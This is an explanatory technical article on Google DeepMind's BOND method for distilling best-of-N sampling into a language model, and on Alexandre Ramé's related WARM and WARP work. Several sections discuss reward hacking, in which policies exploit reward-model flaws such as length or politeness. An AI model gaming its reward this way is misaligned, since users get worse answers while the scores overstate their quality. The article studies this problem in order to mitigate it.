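# BOND: training a language model to match best-of-N sampling, and Alexandre Ramé's part in it

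## Best-of-N sampling, and Ramé's part in BOND

BOND, short for Best-of-N Distillation, is a method for training large language models to give answers that people prefer. Twenty researchers at Google DeepMind, including Alexandre Ramé, released it in July 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It builds on best-of-N sampling, which means having a model write several answers to the same question, scoring them all and keeping the best. This works well but multiplies the computation needed for every answer. BOND trains the model to reach similar quality in one attempt.

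### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual training of a language model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers. The third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further improves its answers, and BOND is a method for this stage.

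Researchers working on RLHF call the language model a *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole answer, so the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and generating an answer means sampling from that distribution. The *reference policy* is the model before RLHF, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning.

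People cannot grade the huge number of answers that a policy produces during training, so a second model, the *reward model*, scores them instead. It is usually a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Annotators look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train the reward model to give preferred answers higher scores. The standard loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The annotators' judgments are noisy. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a paper on making reward models more reliable, cites an agreement rate of only 72.6% between annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained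 with RLHF.

With a reward model in hand, standard RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy writes. The second is a penalty, weighted by the coefficient β, for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If only two answers exist, and training shifts their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence from the new policy to the old is about 0.37, while the divergence from the old policy to the new is about 0.51. BOND makes use of this difference.

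The penalty is mainly meant to prevent forgetting and to keep the policy among the kinds of answers that the reward model can score reliably. Forgetting is a risk because RLHF uses a fairly narrow set of prompts, and a policy that changes too much can lose abilities it acquired in pre-training. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) also warn of a loss of variety in the answers.

The penalty also has a price, because holding the policy back limits the reward it can reach. The experiments in *WARP* with Gemma 7B, an open Google model, show how awkward the choice of β can be. With β at zero, the reward shot up, largely because the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model, and the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 training steps, at which point the researchers stopped the run. With β at 0.1 the reward soon got stuck at about −0.62. With β at 0.01 it got further, to about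 −0.46, before it stalled too. (Only differences between these scores mean anything, so the minus signs are harmless.)

### Reward overoptimization

If tired annotators comparing summaries tend to pick the longer one, the reward model fitted to their choices will score longer summaries higher. At first this does no harm, since a slightly longer summary often includes something useful that a shorter one left out. But as training continues to favor length, the summaries eventually fill with padding and get worse even as their scores rise. This is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw. Ramé and colleagues name length, bullet points and politeness as shortcuts that annotators fall back on, and needless verbosity as one of the results.

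The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Checking real quality at every stage of training would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

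For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it still held at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores.

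In their reinforcement learning runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the KL penalty coefficient. The penalty, a standard part of RLHF, worked like stopping early. It limited the damage but did not improve real quality at a given distance. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Limiting the distance has nevertheless become the consensus remedy, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which finds that the right limit depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons behind the reward model and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. A budget much below log M wastes some of the data, and one much above it risks overoptimization. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold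 increase in the data justifies adding only the same fixed amount to the budget. The formula closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it held for both best-of-N sampling and another way of optimizing the reward.

### Best-of-N sampling and its cost

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. Sessa and colleagues trace the method to 2020 work on summarization by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues.

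Best-of-N sampling is appealing partly because it involves no training run that could go wrong and no β to choose, and anyone who wants more or less optimization can change N. It can also be very effective. In one test in *WARM*, the researchers generated up to 1,000 summaries of each text and used their reward model to pick one. A large language model acting as judge preferred that summary to a randomly picked one up to 92.5% of the time.

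The other attraction is that best-of-N sampling stays close to the reference policy, since every answer it returns is one that the reference policy wrote. Its KL divergence from that policy is about log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows very slowly:

| N | Approximate KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Reinforcement learning runs often go much further than this to get their gains; the unpenalized run in *WARP* had reached 200 when it ended. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) also show theoretically that best-of-N sampling is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a particular transformation of the reward, and that this transformation gives the best possible trade-off between beating the original model and staying close to it.

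Gao and colleagues point out that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without making the answers better or worse. When they compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. So best-of-N sampling uses less KL divergence than reinforcement learning, but this alone does not make its answers better. It can also overoptimize, as the rise and fall of the gold score at large N showed.

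The serious drawback is the amount of computation. Producing N answers takes about N times as much work as producing one, and the reward model has to score them all. With N = 16, the system writes 8,000 words to deliver a 500-word answer. Training happens once, but this extra work is repeated for every question a user asks. The returns also diminish. Going from 16 answers to 32 doubles the computation, while the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted implies a gain in true reward of at most 17% over what 16 answers achieved.

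BOND aims to train a policy whose single answers follow the same distribution as the winners of best-of-N sampling. This moves the extra computation to training, so generating each answer takes no more computation than before.

### What the record shows about Ramé

Ramé is sixth among the BOND paper's twenty authors. Pier Giuseppe Sessa is the first and corresponding author. The acknowledgements thank four other researchers for comments and discussions, but the paper has no statement of what each author contributed, and there is no known public account by Ramé of his own contribution. The method and the claims about it therefore belong to all twenty authors jointly.

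Alexandre Ramé's page on dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists a 2023 doctorate from Sorbonne University on combining neural networks and several papers on averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. He brought this idea to Google DeepMind. In his slides on *WARM*, Ramé introduces himself as a student researcher supervised by Johan Ferret, later a co-author of BOND, and presents the project as applying findings from his doctorate and related work to reward models.

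WARM (Weight Averaged Reward Models) came out in January 2024, with Ramé as first author. All six of his co-authors also worked on BOND. The method trains several reward models from the same pre-trained model, with small differences in settings and data order, and averages their weights into one model. Averaging weights works for networks that share a pre-trained starting point, but not for networks trained separately from scratch. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. When the researchers deliberately swapped a quarter of the preference labels, it memorized fewer of the wrong ones than a group of models whose scores were averaged. In the main test, on summarization, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. A language model again judged the comparisons in place of human raters.

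WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) followed in June 2024, a month before BOND, with Ramé again as first author and Sessa among the co-authors. Ramé and colleagues describe it as a response to WARM that averages the policies themselves. During training, the KL penalty measures distance from a running average of the policy's own past weights, which changes slowly, rather than from a fixed reference policy. The researchers train several policies this way, merge them, and then move the merged model part of the way back towards its starting point. Another round can start from the result. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, Gemma 7B scored 0.07 with the running average alone and 0.18 after three rounds of WARP. Two more rounds brought no improvement. WARP requires a lot of compute because every round needs several complete reinforcement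 learning runs.

Sessa and colleagues call BOND complementary to WARM and WARP. All three use more computation in training to get a better model that takes no more computation to run. WARM uses it for extra reward models, WARP for extra policies, and BOND for generating and comparing extra answers. BOND also shares WARP's slowly moving average, and Sessa and colleagues cite WARP when they report that the average makes training more stable. This is the most specific documented link between Ramé's own projects and BOND, but it does not show who proposed using the average in BOND, since eight BOND authors, including Sessa and Ramé, had worked on WARP. Google DeepMind later combined the three methods for its Gemma 3 models, whose reinforcement learning stage builds on improved versions of each, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

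## Calculating the distribution that the policy should match

Sampling from the best-of-N distribution is easy, but BOND also needs the probability that best-of-N sampling would return a given answer written by the policy in training. Sessa and colleagues derive an exact formula for this probability. The formula also shows how best-of-N sampling relates to ordinary RLHF.

### The formula

For a given prompt and a possible answer y, let q, the reward quantile of y, be the chance that a random answer from the reference policy scores no better than y, and let s be the chance that it scores strictly worse. Suppose for now that no two answers have the same score. Then q exceeds s by π_ref(y), the chance of drawing y.

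Best-of-N sampling returns y or something worse only if all N draws score no better than y, which happens with probability q^N. It returns something strictly worse than y with probability s^N. Subtracting gives

π_BoN(y) = q^N − s^N

This is the route that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take. Sessa and colleagues look instead at where y first turns up among the draws. If it first appears at draw i, the i − 1 draws before it must score strictly worse and the N − i draws after it must score no better, so the probability is s^(i−1) · π_ref(y) · q^(N−i). Adding this up over all positions gives Theorem 1 of the BOND paper:

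π_BoN(y) = π_ref(y) · q^(N−1) · Σ_{i=1..N} (s/q)^(i−1)

The second form is longer, but it shows best-of-N sampling as a reweighting of the reference policy. Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, and N = 4:

| Answer | π_ref | q | s | q³ | Sum | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Decent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.512 | 2.260 | 0.3471 |
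| Excellent | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.952 | 0.5904 |

The poor answer wins only if it comes up four times in a row, so its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.5⁴.

The factor q^(N−1) is the chance that none of the other N − 1 draws beats y. It shrinks exponentially as N grows, and fastest for the worst answers. The sum is needed because any of the N draws could produce y. Its value always lies between 1 and N, since multiplying by N itself would count an outcome with two copies of y twice. For the excellent answer the sum is 2.95 instead of 4, because a model with so few answers often produces the same one more than once.

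A language model writing a few paragraphs almost never produces the same text twice, so the sum is close to N for nearly every answer. Best-of-N sampling therefore multiplies an answer's probability by about N · q^(N−1). With N = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, an answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and an answer near the 83rd percentile stays about as likely as before.

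Sessa and colleagues assume that no two answers have equal scores, noting that any fixed ordering can separate ties. Their formula also holds with ties if the sampler keeps whichever of the tied answers it drew first. Then q^N − s^N is the probability that the sampler keeps an answer from the tied group.

### Distance from the reference policy

In the example, the KL divergence from best-of-4 to the reference policy is the average of the multipliers' natural logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities: 0.0625 · log 0.125 + 0.3471 · log 1.157 + 0.5904 · log 2.952, or about 0.56 nats. The usual formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.636 nats.

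The discrepancy arises because the usual formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved. Many papers had treated it as an equality. The formula ignores the chance of sampling the same answer more than once. If the excellent answer has probability 0.2, best-of-N sampling with a very large N can at most return it every time, which gives a divergence of log 5, or 1.61, while the formula keeps growing with N. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, with two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69.

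The size of the error depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 1,000 and no answer more likely than one in a billion, that bound is about 0.002, which is negligible. But the error can be much larger for prompts with short, predictable answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already substantially inaccurate at N = 20.

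They also propose an estimate that uses the reference probability of the returned answer. In the three-answer example, it averages about 0.61, so it removes only part of the error. In their own numerical tests, the estimate stayed close to the true divergence.

Researchers who used the formula to plot reward against KL divergence overstated the divergence for best-of-N sampling, so its real trade-off between the two is at least as good as the published curves show.

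A similar bound holds for the win rate, the chance that a best-of-N answer beats a single answer from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. The comparison uses N + 1 sampled answers, N for best-of-N sampling and one for its opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is N/(N + 1), or a little less when repeated answers cause ties. For N = 4 the bound is 80%, and the win rate in the example is 77.3%.

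### Best-of-N sampling as a form of RLHF

The policy that maximizes the standard RLHF objective, with penalty coefficient β, has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The reason is that the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π*), so it is highest when the two policies coincide. RLHF is therefore a reweighting of the reference policy too, with exp(r/β) as the multiplier. Theorem 1 has a different multiplier, but a suitable choice of reward makes them equal. Sessa and colleagues set β = 1/(N − 1) and use the reward

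r_BOND(y) = log q + (1/(N − 1)) · log Σ_{i=1..N} (s/q)^(i−1)

With these choices, best-of-N sampling is the exact optimum of the standard RLHF objective. In the example, the three rewards are −0.693, 0.049 and 0.361. Dividing them by β = 1/3 and exponentiating gives 0.125, 1.157 and 2.952, the same multipliers as before.

Only the ratio r/β affects the optimum, so other ways of splitting it between reward and coefficient would work equally well. This split is convenient because the reward hardly depends on N. The reward's main term is the log reward quantile, and the correction lies between 0 and log N/(N − 1), which is about 0.46 for N = 4 and 0.07 for N = 64. With just three answers, the correction matters, because leaving it out would give probabilities of 15%, 37% and 48% instead of 6%, 35% and 59%. For a real model, the correction is nearly the same for most answers, and adding the same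 amount to every reward doesn't change the optimum.

Choosing N therefore amounts to choosing the strength of the KL penalty. N = 2 corresponds to a coefficient of 1, and N = 16 to 1/15. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) derived the best-of-N distribution independently at about the same time, in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*. They point out that the optimum returns to the reference policy as N approaches 1, and produces only the highest-scoring answer as N goes to infinity. Ordinary RLHF behaves the same way when β becomes very large or very small.

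In general, however, best-of-N sampling is not the optimum for the reward model's raw scores, as Amini and colleagues note. Joy Qiping Yang and colleagues show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that the two become equivalent in the limit of long answers. This link is weaker than the exact one above because their proof needs simplifying assumptions about the model and an N that grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

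### Only the ranking matters

The scores affect q and s only through how they rank the answers. If the reward model scores the three answers 1, 2 and 3, best-of-4 returns them with the probabilities in the table. Scores of 1, 2 and 300 would give the same probabilities.

RLHF on the raw scores behaves very differently. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 18%, 29% and 53% if their scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the scores are 1, 2 and 300, the chance of anything but the excellent answer is about one in 10^129. A larger β would make that result less extreme, but RLHF normally applies one β to all prompts, and the spread of scores can vary a lot between them. The quantile avoids this problem by putting every prompt on the same scale.

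There is a good argument for ignoring the size of the scores, because the comparisons behind most reward models record which answer is better but not by how much. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, even question whether a true numerical reward exists in such cases, beyond the ranking it implies. The argument fails when the scores have a meaningful scale. If the reward is the number of tests that a program passes, the size of the difference between 3 and 300 is informative, and best-of-N sampling ignores it. Gui and colleagues express the same reservation about using win rates as the goal.

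Insensitivity to scale also does not protect against a wrong ranking. If the reward model ranks a bad answer highest, best-of-N sampling will favor it, however small the margin. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, provided the reward model orders most pairs of typical answers correctly. In the same setting, too large an N still leads to reward hacking.

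### Why bad answers cost so much

The BOND reward also takes the logarithm of the quantile. An answer at the top of the reference distribution has a log quantile of 0, a median answer has −0.69, and one at the first percentile has −4.6. Moving from the first percentile to the second therefore raises the reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top, while moving from the 98th percentile to the 99th raises it by only 0.01.

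A policy that writes top answers nine times in ten, and a first-percentile answer the tenth time, has an average quantile of 0.90, against 0.65 for one that always writes answers at the 65th percentile. But its average log quantile is slightly worse, −0.46 against −0.43. The reward thus encourages avoiding bad answers more than producing good ones, as Sessa and colleagues write. They conjecture that this, together with the insensitivity to scale, makes reward hacking less likely.

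Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had already argued for a similar reward, the log of the probability that an answer beats a fixed, reasonably good one. They consider two answers that would beat it 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet RLHF with a coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the second answer by 10 when the reward is the raw score, compared with 1.01 when it is the log probability. For answers at the same two quantiles, the main BOND factor, q^(N−1), multiplies the odds by 1.01 at N = 2 and by only 1.15 at N = 16.

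Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and got better results from the transformed rewards at every level of KL divergence they compared. This is encouraging for rewards of this general shape, but they did not test the BOND reward itself.

### How close best-of-N sampling comes to the best trade-off

Gui and colleagues ask which policy has the highest win rate against the reference policy for a given KL divergence. A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its answers, so this is again standard RLHF, now with the plain quantile q as the reward. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(c · q), up to a constant, where c depends on the allowed divergence.

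Best-of-N sampling uses the log quantile as its reward instead, so it is not quite optimal by this measure, but the difference is tiny. Near the top of the distribution, where best-of-N sampling puts most of its weight, log q is almost equal to q − 1, so the two rewards are nearly interchangeable. Gui and colleagues find that the gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N sampling wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy about 67.6%. In the three-answer example, the best possible policy at the same divergence would win 77.4% of comparisons, against 77.3% for best-of-4. It would return the excellent answer slightly more often (62% against 59%), but also the poor one (8% against 6%).

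Their training method, BoNBoN, uses the same target as BOND. It draws n answers per prompt from the reference policy, keeps the best and the worst, and combines two losses. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best answers. The second uses the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers. This log ratio is higher under the best-of-n distribution than under the reference policy, by an average of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18.2 for n = 8, and the loss pushes the policy towards that difference. Fine-tuning on the best answers alone barely improved the model. The ratio loss alone allowed the probabilities of both answers to fall, as long as the worse one fell further, and the model drifted towards very long answers.

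Gui and colleagues tested the combination on dialogue and summarization with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using n = 8 and an existing reward model to score the answers. BoNBoN reached high win rates, around 85% in one dialogue comparison, with little change in answer length. At settings with similar win rates, DPO and IPO, two methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, sometimes nearly doubled the average length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect such changes.

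BoNBoN did less well in tests by Amini and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs with the best trade-offs between quality and KL divergence. BoNBoN accounted for 4% of these runs under one measure of quality and 7% under the other, while Amini and colleagues' own method, which also targets the best-of-N distribution, accounted for half under both. Methods that target the same distribution can therefore produce quite different policies.

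## Training the policy, step by step

Theorem 1 gives the exact target, but nobody can compute an answer's reward quantile exactly, because that would mean scoring everything the reference policy could write. Training has to estimate it from a few samples. Generating samples is the slowest part of RLHF, so much of BOND's design is meant to keep their number small.

### Estimating the reward quantile

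The simplest method is to draw k answers to the same prompt from the reference policy and calculate the share that score no better than the answer in question. Sessa and colleagues used k = 16 when they tested BOND on XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The policy in those tests was T5, an older Google language model, and the reward model scored whether a summary followed from the article.

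Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of an answer's quantile, with a standard error of 0.125 for an answer of median quality. This is a bigger problem for poor answers because the BOND reward takes the logarithm of the estimate. An answer at the 10th percentile has a 19% chance of scoring worse than all 16 samples, which makes the estimate zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so an implementation needs some floor. Amini and colleagues show that the logarithm of a sampled quantile is too low on average, although the error disappears as the number of samples grows.

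The alternative is to train a second language model to predict the quantile. Sessa and colleagues started it from the reference policy and trained it as a classifier, using one fresh reference answer per prompt to set the label. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs the probability that a fresh reference answer would score no better. With N = 8, the policy ended up about as close to the best-of-N distribution as it did with quantiles estimated from 16 samples. A learned model can generalize to similar prompts, but it also has to be trained and run. The researchers describe their version as quite naive, and J-BOND does not use it.

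### Forward and backward KL divergence

Training also needs a measure of how far the policy is from its target. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the policy rarely produces answers that the target often produces. The backward KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), averages over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy often produces answers that the target almost never produces. The choice between them matters because the policy never matches the target perfectly in practice.

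Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers and a bad one, and compare two imperfect policies:

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out policy | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow policy | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favors the first policy, which covers both good answers but writes a bad one a fifth of the time. Backward KL favors the second, which avoids the bad answer but gives almost no probability to one of the good ones. In a real model, this second failure can cause the variety of answers to collapse.

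Minimizing the forward divergence is just supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N answers, since its gradient is −E[∇ log π(y)], averaged over those answers y. This requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on preserving variety in reasoning models, calls such sampling intractable for the usual reinforcement learning target. BOND can sample from its target because best-of-N sampling does so by definition. But supervised training on best-of-N answers has done poorly on its own in the BoNBoN experiments and in those of Amini and colleagues, who could not get a good reward/KL trade-off from it.

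The gradient of the backward divergence is

∇KL(π ‖ π_BoN) = E_π[∇ log π(y) · (log π(y) − log π_BoN(y))]

Since log π_BoN equals log π_ref + (N − 1) · r_BOND, this can also be written as

−(N − 1) · E_π[∇ log π(y) · (r_BOND(y) − (log π(y) − log π_ref(y))/(N − 1))]

This is a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, and the update raises or lowers that answer's probability depending on its reward minus a KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues leave out the correction term in r_BOND, which made little difference in practice. To reduce noise, they also subtract a baseline, the average result for the other answers in the batch.

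BOND combines the two in the Jeffreys divergence:

(1 − w) · KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_BoN)

The weight is written β in the paper and w here, to avoid confusion with the penalty coefficient. With w = 0.5, the spread-out policy in the table scores 0.55 and the narrow policy scores 1.12.

In the XSum tests, Sessa and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 for N = 4, 8 and 16, measuring results with 32 samples per prompt. Unlike training on either divergence alone, w = 0.5 brought the policy close to the target by both measures. The policy's average log quantile was about as high as with backward KL alone and higher than with forward KL alone. They later ran J-BOND on Gemma 7B with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 0.5 again gave the best reward/KL trade-off. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default, though two setups are not enough to show that they are best in general.

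If the target lacks variety, no choice of divergence can restore it. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target in RLHF depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, forward and backward KL both tend to produce a concentrated target. In BOND, a large N also concentrates the target.

### Repeating best-of-2 instead of choosing N

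A larger N brings higher rewards until overoptimization sets in, and that point is hard to predict. A larger N is also harder to train towards. Every supervised example takes N draws, and because the target depends on q^(N−1), the effect of small errors in the estimated quantile grows quickly with N. If the true quantile is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.95, this factor is 18% too high at N = 4 and 30 times its true value at N = 64.

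Sessa and colleagues get around this by repeating best-of-N with a small N. Taking the better of two answers, each of which is already the better of two, gives the best of four. Best-of-2 sampling changes the chance of getting an answer no better than y from q to q², and a second round changes it to q⁴. M perfect rounds give best-of-2^M, so ten equal best-of-1,024.

In iterative BOND, the policy learns to match the best-of-2 answers of an anchor, which starts as a copy of the reference policy. After a set number of steps, the trained policy becomes the new anchor. The policy from each round only approximates its target, and the next round builds on that approximation, so no exact N describes the final model.

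On XSum, the researchers updated the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 with ordinary BOND at N = 4, 8 and 16. The ordinary runs leveled off, starting with the smallest N. The iterative runs kept improving, and best-of-4 improved faster than best-of-2. Iterating therefore reaches high rewards with few samples per step and without a fixed N, but the reward/KL trade-off was essentially the same in all the runs.

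If every round matched its target exactly and the rounds never ended, only answers with a quantile of 1 would survive. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that exact repeated best-of-N sampling converges to an equilibrium of a game between two competing policies. They also show that mixing some of the reference policy back in at every round leads to an equilibrium with a KL penalty, which stops the policy from drifting indefinitely. BOND has no such permanent pull towards the reference policy, so choosing when to stop replaces choosing N.

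More rounds also did little good when Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, with a variant of J-BOND. Between the first round and the third, the model's score fell from 7.86 to 7.78 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, and from 77.7 to 77.4 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. The declines are small, and the variant was a baseline for a competing method, but these results are a reason to check quality between rounds.

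Sessa and colleagues compare BOND to iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei. In iterated amplification, extra computation improves a model's output, the model learns to produce the better output directly, and the process repeats. BOND uses the extra computation to write several answers and compare their rewards. The comparison is fair for this loop, but iterated amplification was meant to help people supervise tasks too hard for them to judge directly, and BOND doesn't do that. It improves the answers from round to round but judges them with the same fixed reward model throughout.

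### One J-BOND update

J-BOND is the practical version of iterative BOND. It needs only three new answers per prompt. One update works like this:

1. The policy writes one answer, y, and the anchor writes two. The reward model scores all three.
2. A supervised step raises the probability of the better anchor answer. This is the forward KL part.
3. If y scores worse than both anchor answers, its reward is −log 16, or about −2.77. Otherwise its reward is 0. The algorithm subtracts log π(y) − log π_anchor(y) as a KL penalty and, optionally, a baseline. The result determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of y. This is the backward KL part.
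4. An extra KL term with weight γ holds the policy closer to the anchor.
5. The anchor's weights move a small fraction η of the way towards the policy's new weights.

At the start of training, the policy and the anchor are identical, so y is the worst of the three answers a third of the time, and the average reward is −0.92. Subtracting that average as the baseline gives −1.85 for a worst-of-three answer and +0.92 for any other answer.

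The reward is all-or-nothing because two samples are too few to estimate a quantile. The estimate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Even a median answer would get 0 a quarter of the time, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Penalizing an answer only when it is the worst of the three keeps the emphasis on avoiding bad answers. The researchers saw no gain from adding a separate reward for answers that beat only one of the two anchor answers.

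The number 16 comes from the median case. Both anchor answers beat y with probability (1 − q)², where q is now the quantile of y among the anchor's answers. If the penalty is a, the expected reward is a · (1 − q)². For a median answer, q = 1/2, and the expected reward should equal the ideal reward, log 0.5. So a/4 = −log 2, which gives a = −4 log 2 = −log 16.

Elsewhere the two rewards differ:

| Quantile q | Ideal reward, log q | Expected J-BOND reward | Probability multiplier, best-of-2 | Probability multiplier, J-BOND reward |
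|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 | 1.80 | 1.86 |

The last two columns show how much more or less likely an answer is than under the anchor, first for true best-of-2 sampling and then for the policy that would be optimal if J-BOND used only its backward part. Both columns assume that the model rarely writes the same answer twice. The approximation is good over most of the range, considering that it uses only two samples.

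J-BOND's substitute for log q fails for very bad answers. Their expected penalty cannot exceed 2.77, while log q has no lower limit, so a first-percentile answer stays about six times as likely as it would be under best-of-2 sampling. This probably matters less over many rounds, since each perfect round would cut the worst answers to about an eighth of their previous probability, and the supervised part still trains on actual best-of-2 answers. But Sessa and colleagues' conjecture that BOND resists reward hacking rests partly on log q's heavy penalty for bad answers, and J-BOND's penalty is weaker. J-BOND also gives even less reward than log q for improving an answer that is already near the top.

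### Settings and ablations

For the Gemma models, Sessa and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts and the Adam optimizer, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 100 warm-up steps. They weighted the two divergences equally and, in the main Gemma 7B runs, set the anchor's update rate η to 0.02. At that rate, the original weights make up less than 2% of the anchor after 200 steps.

To test the moving average, which WARP also uses, they trained Gemma 7B once with it (η = 0.02) and once with an anchor that jumped to the current policy every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL divergence from the reference policy grew much more slowly with the moving average. The smoother anchor seems to have prevented movement that brought no reward. The test did not address whether the answers were also better.

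J-BOND has no fixed N, but the anchor's speed (η) and the weight of the extra KL term (γ) control how quickly the policy moves. In experiments on Gemma 2B, raising η from 0.01 to 0.05 and 0.1 made the reward rise faster. With η fixed at 0.05, raising γ from 0 to 0.5, 1 and 2 slowed the policy's movement away from the reference policy and improved the reward/KL trade-off.

### Errors in the printed formulas

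Anyone implementing J-BOND from the paper should reverse the sign of the extra KL term in Algorithm 2, the pseudo-code for the method. Equation 19 adds γ · KL(π ‖ π_anchor) to the quantity that training minimizes. The gradient of that divergence is

E_π[∇ log π(y) · (log π(y) − log π_anchor(y))]

and Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the same formula. An update that reduces the divergence has to move against this gradient, but the update in Algorithm 2 moves along it. In the July 2024 version, Sessa and colleagues define all three parts of the update with the opposite signs, but the extra KL term is wrong there too.

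The backward part already includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5. The correct sign raises the total weight to 0.5 + γ, but the printed sign error lowers it to 0.5 − γ, so γ = 0.5 would cancel the penalty and a larger value would push the policy away from the anchor. The researchers' code presumably had the right sign, since a larger γ slowed the policy down in their experiments. Any new implementation can be tested by checking for the same slowdown.

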